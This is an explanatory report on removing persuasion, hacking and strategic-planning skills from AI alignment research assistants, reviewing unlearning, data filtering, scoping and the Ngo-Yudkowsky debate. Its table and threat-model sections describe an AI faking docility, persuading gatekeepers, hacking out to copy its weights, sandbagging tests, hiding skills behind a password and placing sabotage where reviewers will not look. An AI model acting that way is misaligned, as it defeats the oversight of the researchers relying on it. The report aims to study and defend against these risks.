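# Removing persuasion, cyber and strategic skills from AI research assistants

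## What would be removed, from what, and why

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Alignment researchers spend their days reading papers, writing code, running experiments on language models (AI systems that produce text) and debating what the results mean. A research assistant is an AI system that does some of this work for them, from answering questions to running experiments.

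A more capable assistant can contribute more to alignment research, but its users will find it harder to tell whether its goals are the ones they intended. An assistant that can find a flaw in a safety scheme also seems able to exploit it. Alignment researchers therefore face a dilemma, because a weak assistant will not help much with a problem they have so far failed to solve, while a strong one may itself be misaligned.

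Some researchers propose removing an AI research assistant's ability to persuade people, break into computers, and plan well enough to outmanoeuvre the people who supervise it, while leaving its other skills intact. Any of these three abilities becomes hazardous once it is strong enough to help an AI escape or defeat human oversight. Fabien Roger argued for a version of this idea in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024). Other researchers doubt that these skills can be separated from research ability, or would rather keep them and restrict their use.

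### Bostrom's list

The three skills come from a list of six "cognitive superpowers" in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what an AI would need to take control of the world. Strategizing means forecasting, setting priorities and planning toward distant goals against intelligent opposition. Social manipulation means modelling and persuading people, including the guards of a confined AI. Hacking means finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, which could bring the AI money and computing power or let it escape confinement. The other three are technology research (designing new technology, including weapons), economic productivity, and intelligence amplification (making AI systems, including itself, more intelligent).

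In Bostrom's takeover story, the AI uses its strategizing skill to make a plan, which may include pretending to be docile for a long time. If it is on an isolated computer, it then either persuades a gatekeeper to connect it to the internet or hacks its way out. The proposal for research assistants amounts to keeping the technology research skill and removing strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, to keep the AI from escaping.

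According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, he counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. A research assistant needs far less ability to endanger its own laboratory, because it only has to out-argue the few people who approve its requests or find one flaw in the machine it runs on.

The list also partly conflicts with the job, because alignment research is research on AI. An alignment assistant has to keep some skill in AI programming, which a chemistry assistant might do without. Bostrom put AI programming under intelligence amplification, the superpower from which he thought a system could acquire all the others.

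Bostrom was unsure whether even ordinary engineering skill could be separated from other skills. He found it conceivable that an AI could have superhuman engineering ability and nothing else, but he thought it might also need a wide range of other abilities to interpret users' requests, predict how a design would behave in the world, handle unforeseen malfunctions and procure materials.

### The worry about stunting

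Bostrom called limiting an AI's faculties or its information "stunting". The dilemma he saw is that a system stunted too little may find a way to make itself more intelligent, while one stunted too much is "just another piece of dumb software". John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, concluded that getting the balance right could be tricky.

Bostrom also doubted that withholding data would make an AI safe. Even if developers gave it only facts about peptide chemistry, those facts would contain clues about the instruments that produced them, the state of human science and the kind of society that does such work. A capable enough reasoner could infer a great deal from them. He was writing about a superintelligence, and experiments are needed to determine how far the point applies to weaker systems. He did allow that preventing a system from developing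 specific cognitive faculties might serve as an auxiliary measure during its development, which is the closest the book comes to the present proposal.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 13*, the same reading group's guide to the stunting chapter, listed taboo subjects for a safe AI, including computers, chip design and structured programming languages. The commenter conceded that the resulting system would be of limited use, though it could excel as a service robot. It would be useless for alignment research, since nearly every experiment in the field is a computer program.

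Participants in that discussion also disagreed over whether it helps that an AI has many abilities at different levels. One thought it does, because developers then have more things they can adjust. Another preferred to slow the whole system down, and pointed to strokes, which destroy some parts of a brain and spare the rest, with widely varying consequences. Most of the experiments on removal since then are relevant to that disagreement.

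The guide also raises an objection to every method of this kind, which is that a limited AI is only a temporary solution, because somebody less careful will eventually build an unlimited one. It replies that a limited AI might help people reach a more stable situation first. The hope is that a research assistant with some skills removed could do this, so the value of the scheme depends on how much research the assistant can still do.

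### The same skill in harmless and harmful work

Each of the three skills has ordinary uses in a laboratory.

| Skill | A harmless task | A harmful task |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion: changing what a person believes or does | Convince a researcher that her favourite result comes from a bug in her data | Convince the same researcher to approve an experiment without the usual safety review |
| Cyber offence: finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | Find a flaw in the sealed-off environment where experiments run, and report it | Use that flaw to copy the assistant's own weights to an outside server |
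| Strategic reasoning: planning toward a goal against people or systems that may resist | Predict how a deceptive model would behave in a safety test, so that researchers can design a better test | Predict which parts of the assistant's work reviewers will skip, and put the sabotage there |

The overlap is large in all three rows. Whether the assistant is correcting the researcher or manipulating her, it has to work out what she believes and which objection she will raise first. Finding a flaw in the sealed-off environment takes the same search whatever the assistant does with the flaw afterward, and the usual way to prove a flaw is real is to exploit it. Strategic reasoning looks like the hardest of the three to remove cleanly, because a safety researcher's job includes thinking through what a hostile AI would do.

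The skills also overlap. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on strategically superhuman AI, describes real-world strategic skill as a combination of predicting individuals and groups, social skills such as persuasion and coalition building, and robust planning over years. On that account, persuasion is part of strategy, so removing it would also weaken strategic skill.

Developers could remove facts as well as skills. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) discusses deleting a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as who built it and how developers train and deploy it. A misaligned system could use such knowledge to exploit the known biases of the people who grade its answers, or to plant security holes in a user's code and later copy itself out through them. Without it, a persuasive or cunning system would know of fewer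 weaknesses to exploit. But deleting this knowledge is a problem for an alignment assistant, because its subject matter is how developers train and test models.

### How developers make a model, and where removal acts

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers set the weights in stages, starting with pretraining. In this stage, a program goes through an enormous amount of text and, after each prediction, adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. The model picks up organic chemistry, French, sales patter and how to write software exploits because the text contains all of them, without anyone having to choose each skill.

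Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, often requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training uses a score for each attempt to strengthen whatever led to the better ones. The score can come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Finally, developers connect the finished model to tools such as a search engine or a command line, making it an assistant that can act.

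The three main ways to remove a skill act before, during and after training. Before training, developers can filter the data, leaving out chosen material so that the model never learns the skill. During training, they can use gradient routing, which lets chosen data update only a chosen part of the network, and then delete that part. After training, they can use unlearning, further training that aims to delete the skill from the finished model.

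Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on controlling what models can do, that developers can filter the data of any training stage, not only pretraining. A filter on the pretraining text therefore gives no protection against a skill the model acquires later, in reinforcement learning.

### Removal, suppression and gating

When a model that used to write working exploits no longer does so after an intervention, the skill may have been removed or only suppressed. Removal means that the model cannot use the skill even if it tries, while suppression means that it no longer shows the skill but still has what it needs to use it. An ordinary test, in which someone asks for an exploit and gets nonsense, does not show which has happened.

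Siddiqui and colleagues sort the common methods by whether they suppress an ability or remove it. Training on examples of refusal or on human preferences mostly suppresses it, as does steering, in which developers shift the model's internal signals while it runs and leave its weights unchanged. Filtering and unlearning are meant to remove it, though the evidence for unlearning has become less favourable because traces of the deleted knowledge can remain and later re-emerge. The researchers consider it an unsolved problem to certify that an ability is absent rather than merely not appearing.

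Deeb and Roger devised a relearning test to check whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. An attacker retrains the model on some of the facts that should have been deleted, then tries to recover other facts of the same kind that nobody could guess from the first set. If the attacker succeeds, the model still contained those other facts after unlearning.

A model that resists extraction may still contain all of its hazardous information. The discussion under Roger's post gives the example of a model that reveals this information only when the prompt contains a password. Suppose that nobody without the password can extract the information, even with full access to the weights. The information is still in the model, but an extraction test would indicate that it had been removed.

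Gating means that developers leave the skill in the model but limit who can use it, through trained refusals, classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers) or access restricted to vetted people. The assistant loses little of its ability, and developers can adjust the limits for each user. But anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the screening, and a model that conceals its intentions may get past a monitor.

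Siddiqui and colleagues give a reason to go further than training for good behaviour and gating access. They argue that alignment training is sensitive to context by design, so a harmful request presented as an educational one may succeed, and that some abilities call for a hard limit that holds in every context. They are mainly concerned with misuse, but the argument is, if anything, stronger for a research assistant, because its users cannot yet confirm that it is aligned.

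### Two threats

Whether a removal "holds up" depends on who is trying to undo it. In human misuse, the adversary is a person with access to either the prompt or the weights. Against someone who can only prompt the model, a removal holds up if no wording draws the skill out. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model, so the strict standard would be that restoring the skill takes as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. Siddiqui and colleagues would accept a weaker standard, because they think an attacker with unlimited resources may always succeed, but that making the skill harder to restore still stops most realistic attackers, whose resources are limited.

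When the assistant is misaligned, the adversary is the model itself. It has no budget in the sense that an outside attacker does, but it may regain a removed skill in three ways. First, it may rediscover the skill by reasoning. Barez and colleagues warn that a model can rebuild deleted knowledge of cyberattacks or chemical synthesis by recombining harmless knowledge that it kept. Second, it may use its tools to look the skill up, since language models can learn from text they are given and a research assistant reads a great deal. Third, its developers may restore the skill by accident when they train the assistant further to do better research. This third route, regrowth, can happen even if the model isn't trying to regain the skill.

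For removal to hold up against the model, the skill must therefore stay absent through the assistant's reading, tool use and later training, or return slowly and openly enough for people to step in. Roger relies on the second possibility. He grants that a model could work out much of the deleted information again, given enough thinking time, but he expects removal to help anyway as long as somebody does at least basic monitoring of the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

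A method can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Even if an outsider with the weights could restore a deleted hacking skill with an afternoon of retraining, an assistant that cannot retrain itself might be unable to recover it. An assistant might also relearn the skill in its first week of reading security papers for its job, even if no outsider could recover it through prompts.

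## The case for removing the skills

If a model lacks the skill to break out of its laboratory, its users have much less need to trust that it won't try. Supporters of removal share this reasoning but disagree about how much to remove and whether the remaining system could still do alignment research.

### What Roger would delete

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Fabien Roger imagines developers training one model and then making variants with or without particular sets of facts. He sorts the information worth deleting by how hard it would be for a model to work out again, and he exempts some AIs because of the work they do.

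| Information to delete | Could a model rediscover it? | AIs that would keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, especially virology | Very hard | None named |
| Most facts about the model's own situation, such as who runs its laboratory and the laboratory's geopolitical position | Very hard | None named |
| What a misaligned AI could do to gain power, including why it might fake good behaviour | Probably feasible with enough thinking time | AIs that work on preventing such failures, such as those doing conceptual alignment research |
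| Known classes of software vulnerability, persuasion strategies, and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) | Probably feasible with enough thinking time | AIs that work on cybersecurity, defences against persuasion, or making monitors resistant to jailbreaks |

Roger supposes that an AI is trying to take over and asks how missing knowledge would hinder it. An AI that knows no biology would struggle to threaten anyone with a bioweapon. One that has never read a description of an AI takeover would have to plan its own without knowing what people outside the laboratory are doing or which countermeasures they have prepared. It also might not know which of its thoughts its overseers can read.

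In Roger's hacking example, 90% of the vulnerabilities a model knows about are fabricated, and it cannot tell which ones are real. The model still knows some working attacks, but trying a fake one would probably expose it. Developers could bring this about by inserting errors into documents and training the model on them. Roger also suggests filtering the training data, or reversing the learning from chosen documents, a method he hopes research into the inner workings of networks will eventually make possible.

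He admits that false facts have drawbacks. Users might receive them as answers, outsiders could compile a list of them, and a company that deceives its models this way may find it harder to make credible promises to those models. A research assistant would also give bad advice to a researcher who asked whether her test environment was secure.

Roger's list is mostly facts, whereas persuasion, hacking and strategy are skills. He argues that the same approach would work for most skills, because skills depend on information. Writing Python requires knowledge of its syntax, and writing a recursive function (one that calls itself) requires knowledge of certain patterns. He was writing about the models of 2024, which he thought could not derive recursion from scratch, especially without space to write out their reasoning. His argument is weaker for later models that reason at length before they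 answer.

One commenter on the post suggested that models may store skills differently from arbitrary facts. If so, researchers might be able to find the part of a network that carries out a skill and edit it directly. They have managed this for a few skills, but not for large collections of unrelated facts.

### Why he thinks deletion can be checked

A misaligned model has a reason to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on a test of dangerous knowledge. Roger thinks the relearning test is fairly resistant to this because the retraining pushes the model to answer correctly. He considers this a major advantage over "coup probes", which look for signs of a takeover attempt in a model's internal activity, because those are much harder to evaluate. The test exposed failures in every unlearning method that he and Aghyad Deeb tried.

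Another commenter worried that the test might be too strict. Even if someone could remove every fact about Harry Potter from a model and nothing else, the gap left behind might match the missing facts so closely that a little retraining could restore them. Roger replied that such a gap would itself be a concern, because a misaligned model might notice it and use its shape to work out the answers. For instance, if developers had replaced each fact with its opposite, the model could recover the truth by reversing its answers.

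The test is harder to apply to skills because it works only when learning some facts doesn't help with the others. Deeb and Roger therefore dropped the skill-based questions from one of their datasets, which consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. A model that practises writing some exploits will get better at writing others, so its improvement after retraining could come from new learning or from knowledge it already had. Roger's claim that deletion is easy to check is thus well supported for a list of known vulnerabilities, but much less so for the ability to find new ones.

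### The limits he concedes

Roger thinks developers cannot robustly delete two kinds of ability. One is using permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose. An AI that helps students with capture-the-flag contests, in which they practise attacking computer systems, has the knowledge to help a criminal attack a real one. The other is rediscovering deleted information or relearning it from text in the prompt. For these cases he would rely on other safeguards, such as monitoring.

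Both limits apply to research assistants, which have dual-use knowledge and read constantly. The second limit also grows with capability, because a stronger model can rediscover more. Roger therefore does not expect deletion to reduce the risk of takeover from radically superintelligent AIs. He wants it for an earlier period, when AIs first become both very dangerous and very useful, and he is more confident that it will help if they reach that point without a radical change in how developers build them. Research assistants would do much of their work in that period, so this limitation weakens the case for deletion less than it might seem to.

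Removing the skills also does little to stop an assistant from deliberately doing poor research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), lists sabotaging research and withholding good work among the things a scheming AI, one that secretly pursues power, might do. An assistant can withhold its best ideas without hacking or persuading anyone. Removing those skills makes it harder for the assistant to escape, but its users still have to judge whether its research is any good.

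### The exception for alignment and security work

Roger's exceptions cover some of the assistants that alignment researchers most want, such as those for conceptual alignment research, which must consider how a misaligned AI might deceive its developers. He exempts any AI used to address such failures, so an assistant that designs experiments to catch deceptive models would presumably also qualify.

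Each exception covers only one subject, however. An assistant for conceptual research would keep its knowledge of deception but could still lose its knowledge of virology, software vulnerabilities and the names of the people running the laboratory. A security assistant could keep its knowledge of software vulnerabilities but lose the literature on AI takeover. If developers made a separate variant for each job, no single assistant would have everything it needed for an escape. This would work only as long as the laboratory could stop the variants from sharing their knowledge, which would be hard if they read one another's reports.

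The exempted assistants are also the ones whose misbehaviour would be hardest to catch. Carlsmith expects people to have more trouble evaluating conceptual alignment research, which they can check mostly by thinking about it, than empirical research, which they can check by experiment. The assistant that knows most about how an AI might deceive people would therefore produce the work they are least able to verify. Similarly, an assistant that makes monitors more resistant to jailbreaks would know the jailbreaks most likely to work on its own monitor.

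How much this matters depends on how much research falls under the exceptions. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI that matches top human experts at alignment research mainly by doing a lot of empirical work, without major conceptual advances that experiments cannot test. If he is right, assistants that know nothing about takeover strategy could do much of the work, such as improving the tools for inspecting networks. But Roger's exception would still apply to empirical work on deception itself.

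### An AI that does not model people

In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described a more drastic design, "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to make sure its reasoning covered nothing else. The model would learn little about human behaviour, so it should be much worse at tricking people than a model trained on human conversation.

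Kumar and Garrabrant give a fuller argument for building AI this way in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city and presents it with supporting evidence. People approve the design if it looks good to them. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also has an accurate model of its reviewers, it may have found a design whose flaws they would miss. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, which makes the score a weaker measure of how well the student knows the subject.

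Suppose, for illustration, that half of an AI's designs are good and reviewers approve every good one. If one bad design in ten gets through by luck, about 91% of the approved designs are good. If the AI understands the reviewers well enough to get nine bad designs in ten past them, the figure falls to about 53%. The reviewers are equally careful in both cases, but in the second their approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good.

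The same reasoning applies to a research assistant, whose users read its proposals and decide which ones to trust. Kumar and Garrabrant add that some of the problem remains even if a system doesn't model humans. People reject and rework systems whose flaws they notice, so over many rounds they tend to keep the systems whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its reviewers.

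They also think a system that models people accurately is only a small step from one that manipulates them, so an ordinary programming mistake could turn one into the other. They advise developers to decide early whether a system should model people at all, and they think an AI trained in virtual worlds is much less likely to acquire such models than one trained on human text and video. Research assistants built on language models have already learned from human text, so their developers would have to remove what STEM AI would never have learned.

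Hubinger's own assessment of STEM AI was mixed. He thought the best-performing version possible would probably have goals that conflicted with human interests, such as acquiring resources, which help with almost any other aim. The absence of human modelling might prevent this in practice. Even then, a model confined to scientific problems could build other models without that limit. He also did not know how well training on science alone would compete with training in other domains, though he thought successes in areas such as protein folding and nanotechnology could be valuable enough to make up for the system's narrowness.

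Hubinger's most damaging conclusion was that STEM AI could not do alignment research. The design is safe because the model never thinks about people, but aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them. A STEM AI might even make matters worse by speeding up other technology, including the technology for building dangerous AI, without matching progress on alignment. Hubinger thought the system might still help indirectly, through projects such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but he was unsure that this would work. A developer who wants an alignment assistant therefore has to accept some modelling of people and try to remove only its more dangerous uses.

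### Keeping only what the task needs

AI safety researcher Stephen Casper uses the term "scoping" for the general practice of limiting a model to the abilities its intended use requires. In passive scoping, developers decide what the model should be able to do and try to make it incapable of everything else. In active scoping, they identify the abilities they consider dangerous and remove them.

Casper argues for scoping mainly because it might prevent failures that nobody has foreseen. Developers can train a model to refuse only the requests they have thought of, whereas a model without unnecessary abilities has fewer ways to go wrong. This is mostly an argument for passive scoping, since active scoping requires someone to identify the danger first. Removing persuasion, hacking and strategy is active scoping, so it would miss any other hazardous skill that nobody had thought to list.

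Casper doubts that ordinary fine-tuning can remove these skills. Several studies he cites suggest that it changes a model's underlying abilities very little and that developers are in effect putting a thin wrapper around what the model learned in pretraining. In one of them, as few as ten examples undid a model's safety training. Casper prefers to curate the training data or change the network's internal workings, although he notes that researchers have worked mostly on editing facts and behavioural tendencies and have done little on skills.

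Roger also sets a high standard for success. A scoped model should still lack the ability when someone asks in an unusual language, uses a jailbreak, or fine-tunes it a little. It should do no better on new problems in the forbidden area even when given the relevant papers. Roger thinks deletion can't meet this last requirement.

Passive scoping is attractive only if alignment research needs a fairly small set of abilities. In a 2022 statement reproduced in *OpenAI's alignment plans*, OpenAI claimed that alignment research requires only "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant domains, and it expected these to be easier to align than general-purpose systems. The claim does not specify which domains are relevant. If they include human psychology and computer security, a narrow assistant might still have two of the three hazardous skills.

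Carlsmith gives a more specific reason to think that an assistant could do without long-range strategy. Alignment research has a distant goal, but each assistant could work on a limited task with a near-term goal, such as running one experiment. He doubts that this work requires AIs that understand their own situation and plan toward long-term goals of their own, both of which he considers prerequisites for scheming. But his argument is partly about an AI's goals, and an assistant with only short-term goals could still be good at strategy.

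### Capability control as a separate goal

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should treat limits on what a model can do as a goal in its own right, not a by-product of alignment. They call this capability control and divide its methods into three layers: choosing the training data, changing the model's weights or internal signals, and restricting the finished system from outside. Their position is broader than the case for removal because the third layer includes gating.

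They want all three layers because each has a different weakness. Filtering works only if developers find nearly every document that teaches the skill. Changes to the weights can succeed with a less complete list of examples, but further training may reverse them. Outside restrictions can sometimes give a firm guarantee, for instance by blocking a tool whatever the model tries to do, but they don't work against someone who has downloaded the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend outside restrictions for cases where a model assembles something dangerous from harmless knowledge, because filtering would not prevent this.

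They consider the objection that a fully aligned model would not misuse its abilities, so developers would not need to limit them. They reply that developers need a safeguard in case alignment fails. They also suspect that most of the performance loss usually blamed on alignment training comes from the restrictions mixed in with it, and they point to models that refuse harmless requests. If they are right, spreading the restrictions over several layers might reduce performance less than putting them all into the final training. They offer this as a conjecture, because current training methods combine alignment and restrictions so closely that their effects on performance are hard to separate.

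The other objection is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove a hazardous skill without damaging general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that removal is worthwhile even if it only makes a skill harder for human attackers to recover. A misaligned assistant would likewise need extra reasoning, reading and trial and error to rebuild the skill, which would give its overseers more chances to notice.

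## The case that research ability brings the skills with it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that an AI could solve the alignment problem without also being able to outwit people. He defended this view in *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, an online conversation with the alignment researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. Ngo hoped that AIs could make a breakthrough in alignment before they became able to take over the world.

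Yudkowsky's remarks there and in *AGI ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, fit together into an argument with four steps:

1. Hard research requires a search through many possible plans for the few that reach a distant goal.
2. The abilities that make such a search effective work on almost any subject.
3. A system that can search this well for research plans can therefore also search for ways to influence people or break into computers.
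4. If developers delete what the system knows about influencing people or breaking into computers, it can work the deleted skill out again.

If every step of the argument holds, developers cannot remove persuasion, cyber and strategic skills from an assistant without making it useless for hard research. Yudkowsky did not set the argument out in this form, and he asked people not to present any one of his points as the main one. He said he emphasised different points in conversation depending on what the other person doubted.

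### From proofs to experiments

Ngo began with mathematics, where he expected that an AI could become far better than any human at proving theorems without having goals in the real world. Yudkowsky thought this might be possible, because an AI could perhaps prove a famous conjecture by memorising a vast number of fairly shallow patterns and searching deeply through combinations of them. A computer could then check the proof. He said that if one such proof would save the world, he would make it his priority.

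Yudkowsky considered science more dangerous than mathematics for several reasons. People have to judge scientific results, whereas a machine can check a proof. The AI also needs a model of the real world to form hypotheses about it. It usually has to search for experiments whose outcomes will distinguish one hypothesis from another, which is already planning, because the AI chooses actions for their consequences. He thought an AI that only analyses data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran would be an intermediate case, more dangerous than a theorem prover but perhaps less so than an active scientist.

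An alignment assistant could resemble either the collider analyst or the active scientist, depending on its job. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith imagines AIs that take over the whole research process, including finding new ideas, criticising them, choosing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Such an assistant would have to plan. One that only analysed experiments designed by people would be closer to the collider analyst, and Yudkowsky's argument would apply to it less strongly.

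Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation, added that a plan can be dangerous whatever kind of system produces it. He imagined a plan for founding a company that would succeed almost every time somebody followed it. To be that reliable despite competition, the plan might include superhuman methods for finding and exploiting competitors' psychological weak points. An AI that wrote this plan would have used strategic and persuasive skill, even if it had no goals of its own.

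### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky compared separating such skills to building a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. Developers might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still know how, because almost everything it had learned about driving red cars would apply to blue ones. In this report's terms, he thought developers could conceivably suppress the skills, but training would not remove them by default.

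His main example of such generality was the human mind. People can design cars, although no part of the brain evolved to do so. Natural selection favored ancestors who were good at chipping handaxes and scheming against one another, and the resulting abilities were general enough that people can also build nuclear power plants. He also pointed to the language model GPT-3, which handled a wider range of subjects than the economist Robin Hanson had expected from a system not trained separately in each.

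Carl Shulman, another participant, suggested that a mind that makes fewer mistakes per step can carry out much longer chains of reasoning, which could bring disproportionate gains in programming, engineering, strategy and persuasion. For example, if a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of such tasks, while one that is right 99.9% of the time will finish about 90%. Training that reduced errors in experiments could therefore also make the assistant much better at long deceptions, even if the data contained no examples of deception.

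The human example supports this case less than it seems to. It shows that minds shaped by social competition can learn physics, but the proposal for research assistants depends on whether minds trained on physics would learn to scheme. Ngo similarly argued that human brains evolved very little for science and a great deal for gaining power, so an AI as good as Einstein at science should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be easier, but thought people who did not understand what the two tasks had in common would overestimate how much easier.

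Ngo replied that ignorance can also mislead people in the other direction, because different abilities tend to look like a single ability when nobody knows how they work. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears and assumed that any mind able to see could also hear.

The car analogy also fits some hazardous skills better than others. It is most convincing for strategic reasoning, which consists largely of the same planning that research requires. It is less convincing for cyber skills, because attacking a particular computer system requires facts that an experiment on language models may never involve.

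### What Yudkowsky thought was possible

*AGI ruin* says that nobody can build a system that can drive only red cars, but its introduction says that none of the difficulties it lists are impossible to solve in principle. In the conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky likewise said that a system that drove only red cars was possible, but that the first red-car driver produced by training would probably drive blue cars too. When asked whether an AI could be good only at designing microscopic machines, without also being superhuman at manipulating people, he answered, "Perhaps, but not by default". He was not sure he could explain how he knew this, which makes the claim hard for others to assess.

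He expected the first workable alignment method to be roughly 98% preventing the AI from thinking about hazardous topics it did not need, and 2% getting it to think safely about one that it did. Supporters of removal want something close to this, but they disagree with him about whether the AI's job can be alignment research. He thought solving alignment would require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than designing microscopic machines.

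### Working out a deleted skill again

*AGI ruin* describes how AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky used the example to argue that human ability is not an upper limit for AI. The example also suggests that withholding human writing about a skill may not prevent a capable system from acquiring it.

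AlphaZero learned through training, in a game with exact rules and a clear winner. It is better evidence that a removed skill could return through further training than that a finished model could recover one just by thinking. An assistant with a command line could get similarly quick feedback on hacking, because it can see at once whether an exploit works. Persuasion should be slower to relearn, since the assistant would need to practise on people, who might notice.

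Yudkowsky also argued that training corrects false beliefs much more reliably than it corrects bad goals. A model with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training changes whatever produced them. This is a problem for Roger's idea to fill a model's memory with fabricated software vulnerabilities. If developers later trained the model on real security tasks, it would learn which vulnerabilities were fake. Training would also tend to restore a deleted fact whenever knowing it improved the model's scores.

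### Ngo's replies

Ngo thought developers could limit an AI by limiting the tasks it trained on. If it had practised only on experiments lasting hours or days, it might reason very well over those periods but forget what it was doing after a week or a month, because training had never rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky included this kind of limit among his own tactics for reducing danger, but he did not think such tactics would make a powerful AI safe. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model, had learned to use about 380 tokens (pieces of text) at a time and then coped with about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase, and Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by a hundredfold one.

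In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a written follow-up, Ngo attributed most of the risk of catastrophe to AIs trained by open-ended reinforcement learning. He thought such training was a long way off, because feedback on long-term results in the real world arrives slowly and rich artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky disagreed that the environments are hard to build, arguing that posing a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it. He gave some weight to the limits on tasks in Ngo's preferred kinds of training, but almost none to their use of human feedback.

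Ngo also asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI designing microscopic machines spent 1% of its time on how to kill its operators, the operators would die. Removal would instead limit what the AI could achieve in that 1%. Whether this helps depends on how far the two tasks draw on the same abilities, since an AI that plans brilliantly when working on the problem may also plan brilliantly when manipulating people.

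Ngo also suggested that an AI could write plans for people to read instead of acting on them. Yudkowsky thought this would offer little protection, because if an AI designs a dangerous strand of DNA, it makes no difference whether the AI sends the sequence to a laboratory itself or a person retypes it into an email. He granted that an AI that planned only for imaginary situations might be somewhat safer, but said that somebody could make it dangerous just by describing the real situation to it. When Ngo later wrote about AIs that answer questions, Yudkowsky asked which limited set of questions would be enough to save the world without requiring dangerously general abilities.

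His objection is strongest where people must follow a plan they cannot understand. It is weaker for empirical work, which they can check by experiment, although they may still miss a deliberate flaw.

### How much useful work is safe

Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that AIs could do some useful work without being capable enough to be dangerous. Ngo noted that programs had mastered chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and protein folding without becoming generally intelligent. He expected this pattern to continue until AIs were superhuman at programming and many kinds of scientific research. Yudkowsky could easily imagine an AI that proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, without endangering anyone. He also thought that an AI with the general ability of a not very bright person, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably be safe, but he was more worried about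 one at Einstein's level.

Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about whether AIs limited to safe work could do enough to prevent disaster. Yudkowsky judged a proposal by whether it enables a "pivotal act", something large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. *AGI ruin* compares weak AIs to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but does nothing to stop a careless competitor. He could think of only one thing an AI barely smarter than a person could do to change the situation, which was to build an aligned AI, and he thought an AI trusted with that job would already have to be aligned. He also expected less than five years between roughly human-level AI and AI that could destroy the world if somebody gave it more computing power. Ngo objected that judging everything by pivotal acts builds in a pessimistic conclusion.

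Language models have since taken on a good deal of research. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, current frontier models can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results, given a description and some supervision. OpenAI and Anthropic were already using models to help interpret the inner workings of other models before coding agents became popular in late 2025. Soares had expected that systems built from shallow patterns would neither save the world nor destroy it, and he admitted that GPT-3 had surprised him. In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-3 was some evidence for a rival view. These successes support Ngo's claim that useful research can come before an AI takeover, but they do not show whether that research will be enough to solve alignment, which Yudkowsky saw as the difficult part.

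### Three separate claims

The argument combines three claims, about shared machinery, rediscovery and what alignment research requires, and each could be true without the others.

If research and the hazardous skills rely on the same mechanisms in a model, then improving or damaging one skill will do the same to the others. This could be true even if a model were slow to rediscover skills that had been removed. A mathematician has the general ability to learn medicine but would still need years of study and practice. The claim would lose support if developers greatly improved a model's research while its hacking, persuasion and strategy stayed weak, even when testers worked hard to draw those skills out. Results from games and planning tasks are relevant to the claim about strategy, and comparisons of coding and hacking ability in recent models are relevant to the claim about hacking.

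Ngo proposed measuring how strongly training pushes an AI toward unwanted skills by comparing the reward it gains from learning to model people with the reward it gains from getting better at its engineering task. If modelling people adds almost no reward, training does little to encourage it. Yudkowsky was unconvinced, because humans acquired the ability to build power plants without any reward for building them.

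An assistant could easily relearn deleted skills even if they had occupied separate parts of its network. For example, if developers deleted the part used for hacking, the assistant might still learn to hack from a manual. Researchers could test this claim by giving a strong assistant with a deleted skill plenty of time, reading material and tools, then measuring how much of the skill it recovers. If it remained far behind an unmodified model, or made many conspicuous attempts before succeeding, the claim would be weaker, and overseers would have the warning that Roger hopes for.

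*AGI ruin* gives a reason to be careful with favourable results on either test. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only in highly capable systems, or to return in those systems after an apparent fix. A weak model's failure to recover a skill is therefore limited evidence about a stronger model. But the same reasoning makes his claims harder to refute before anyone builds the systems he is worried about.

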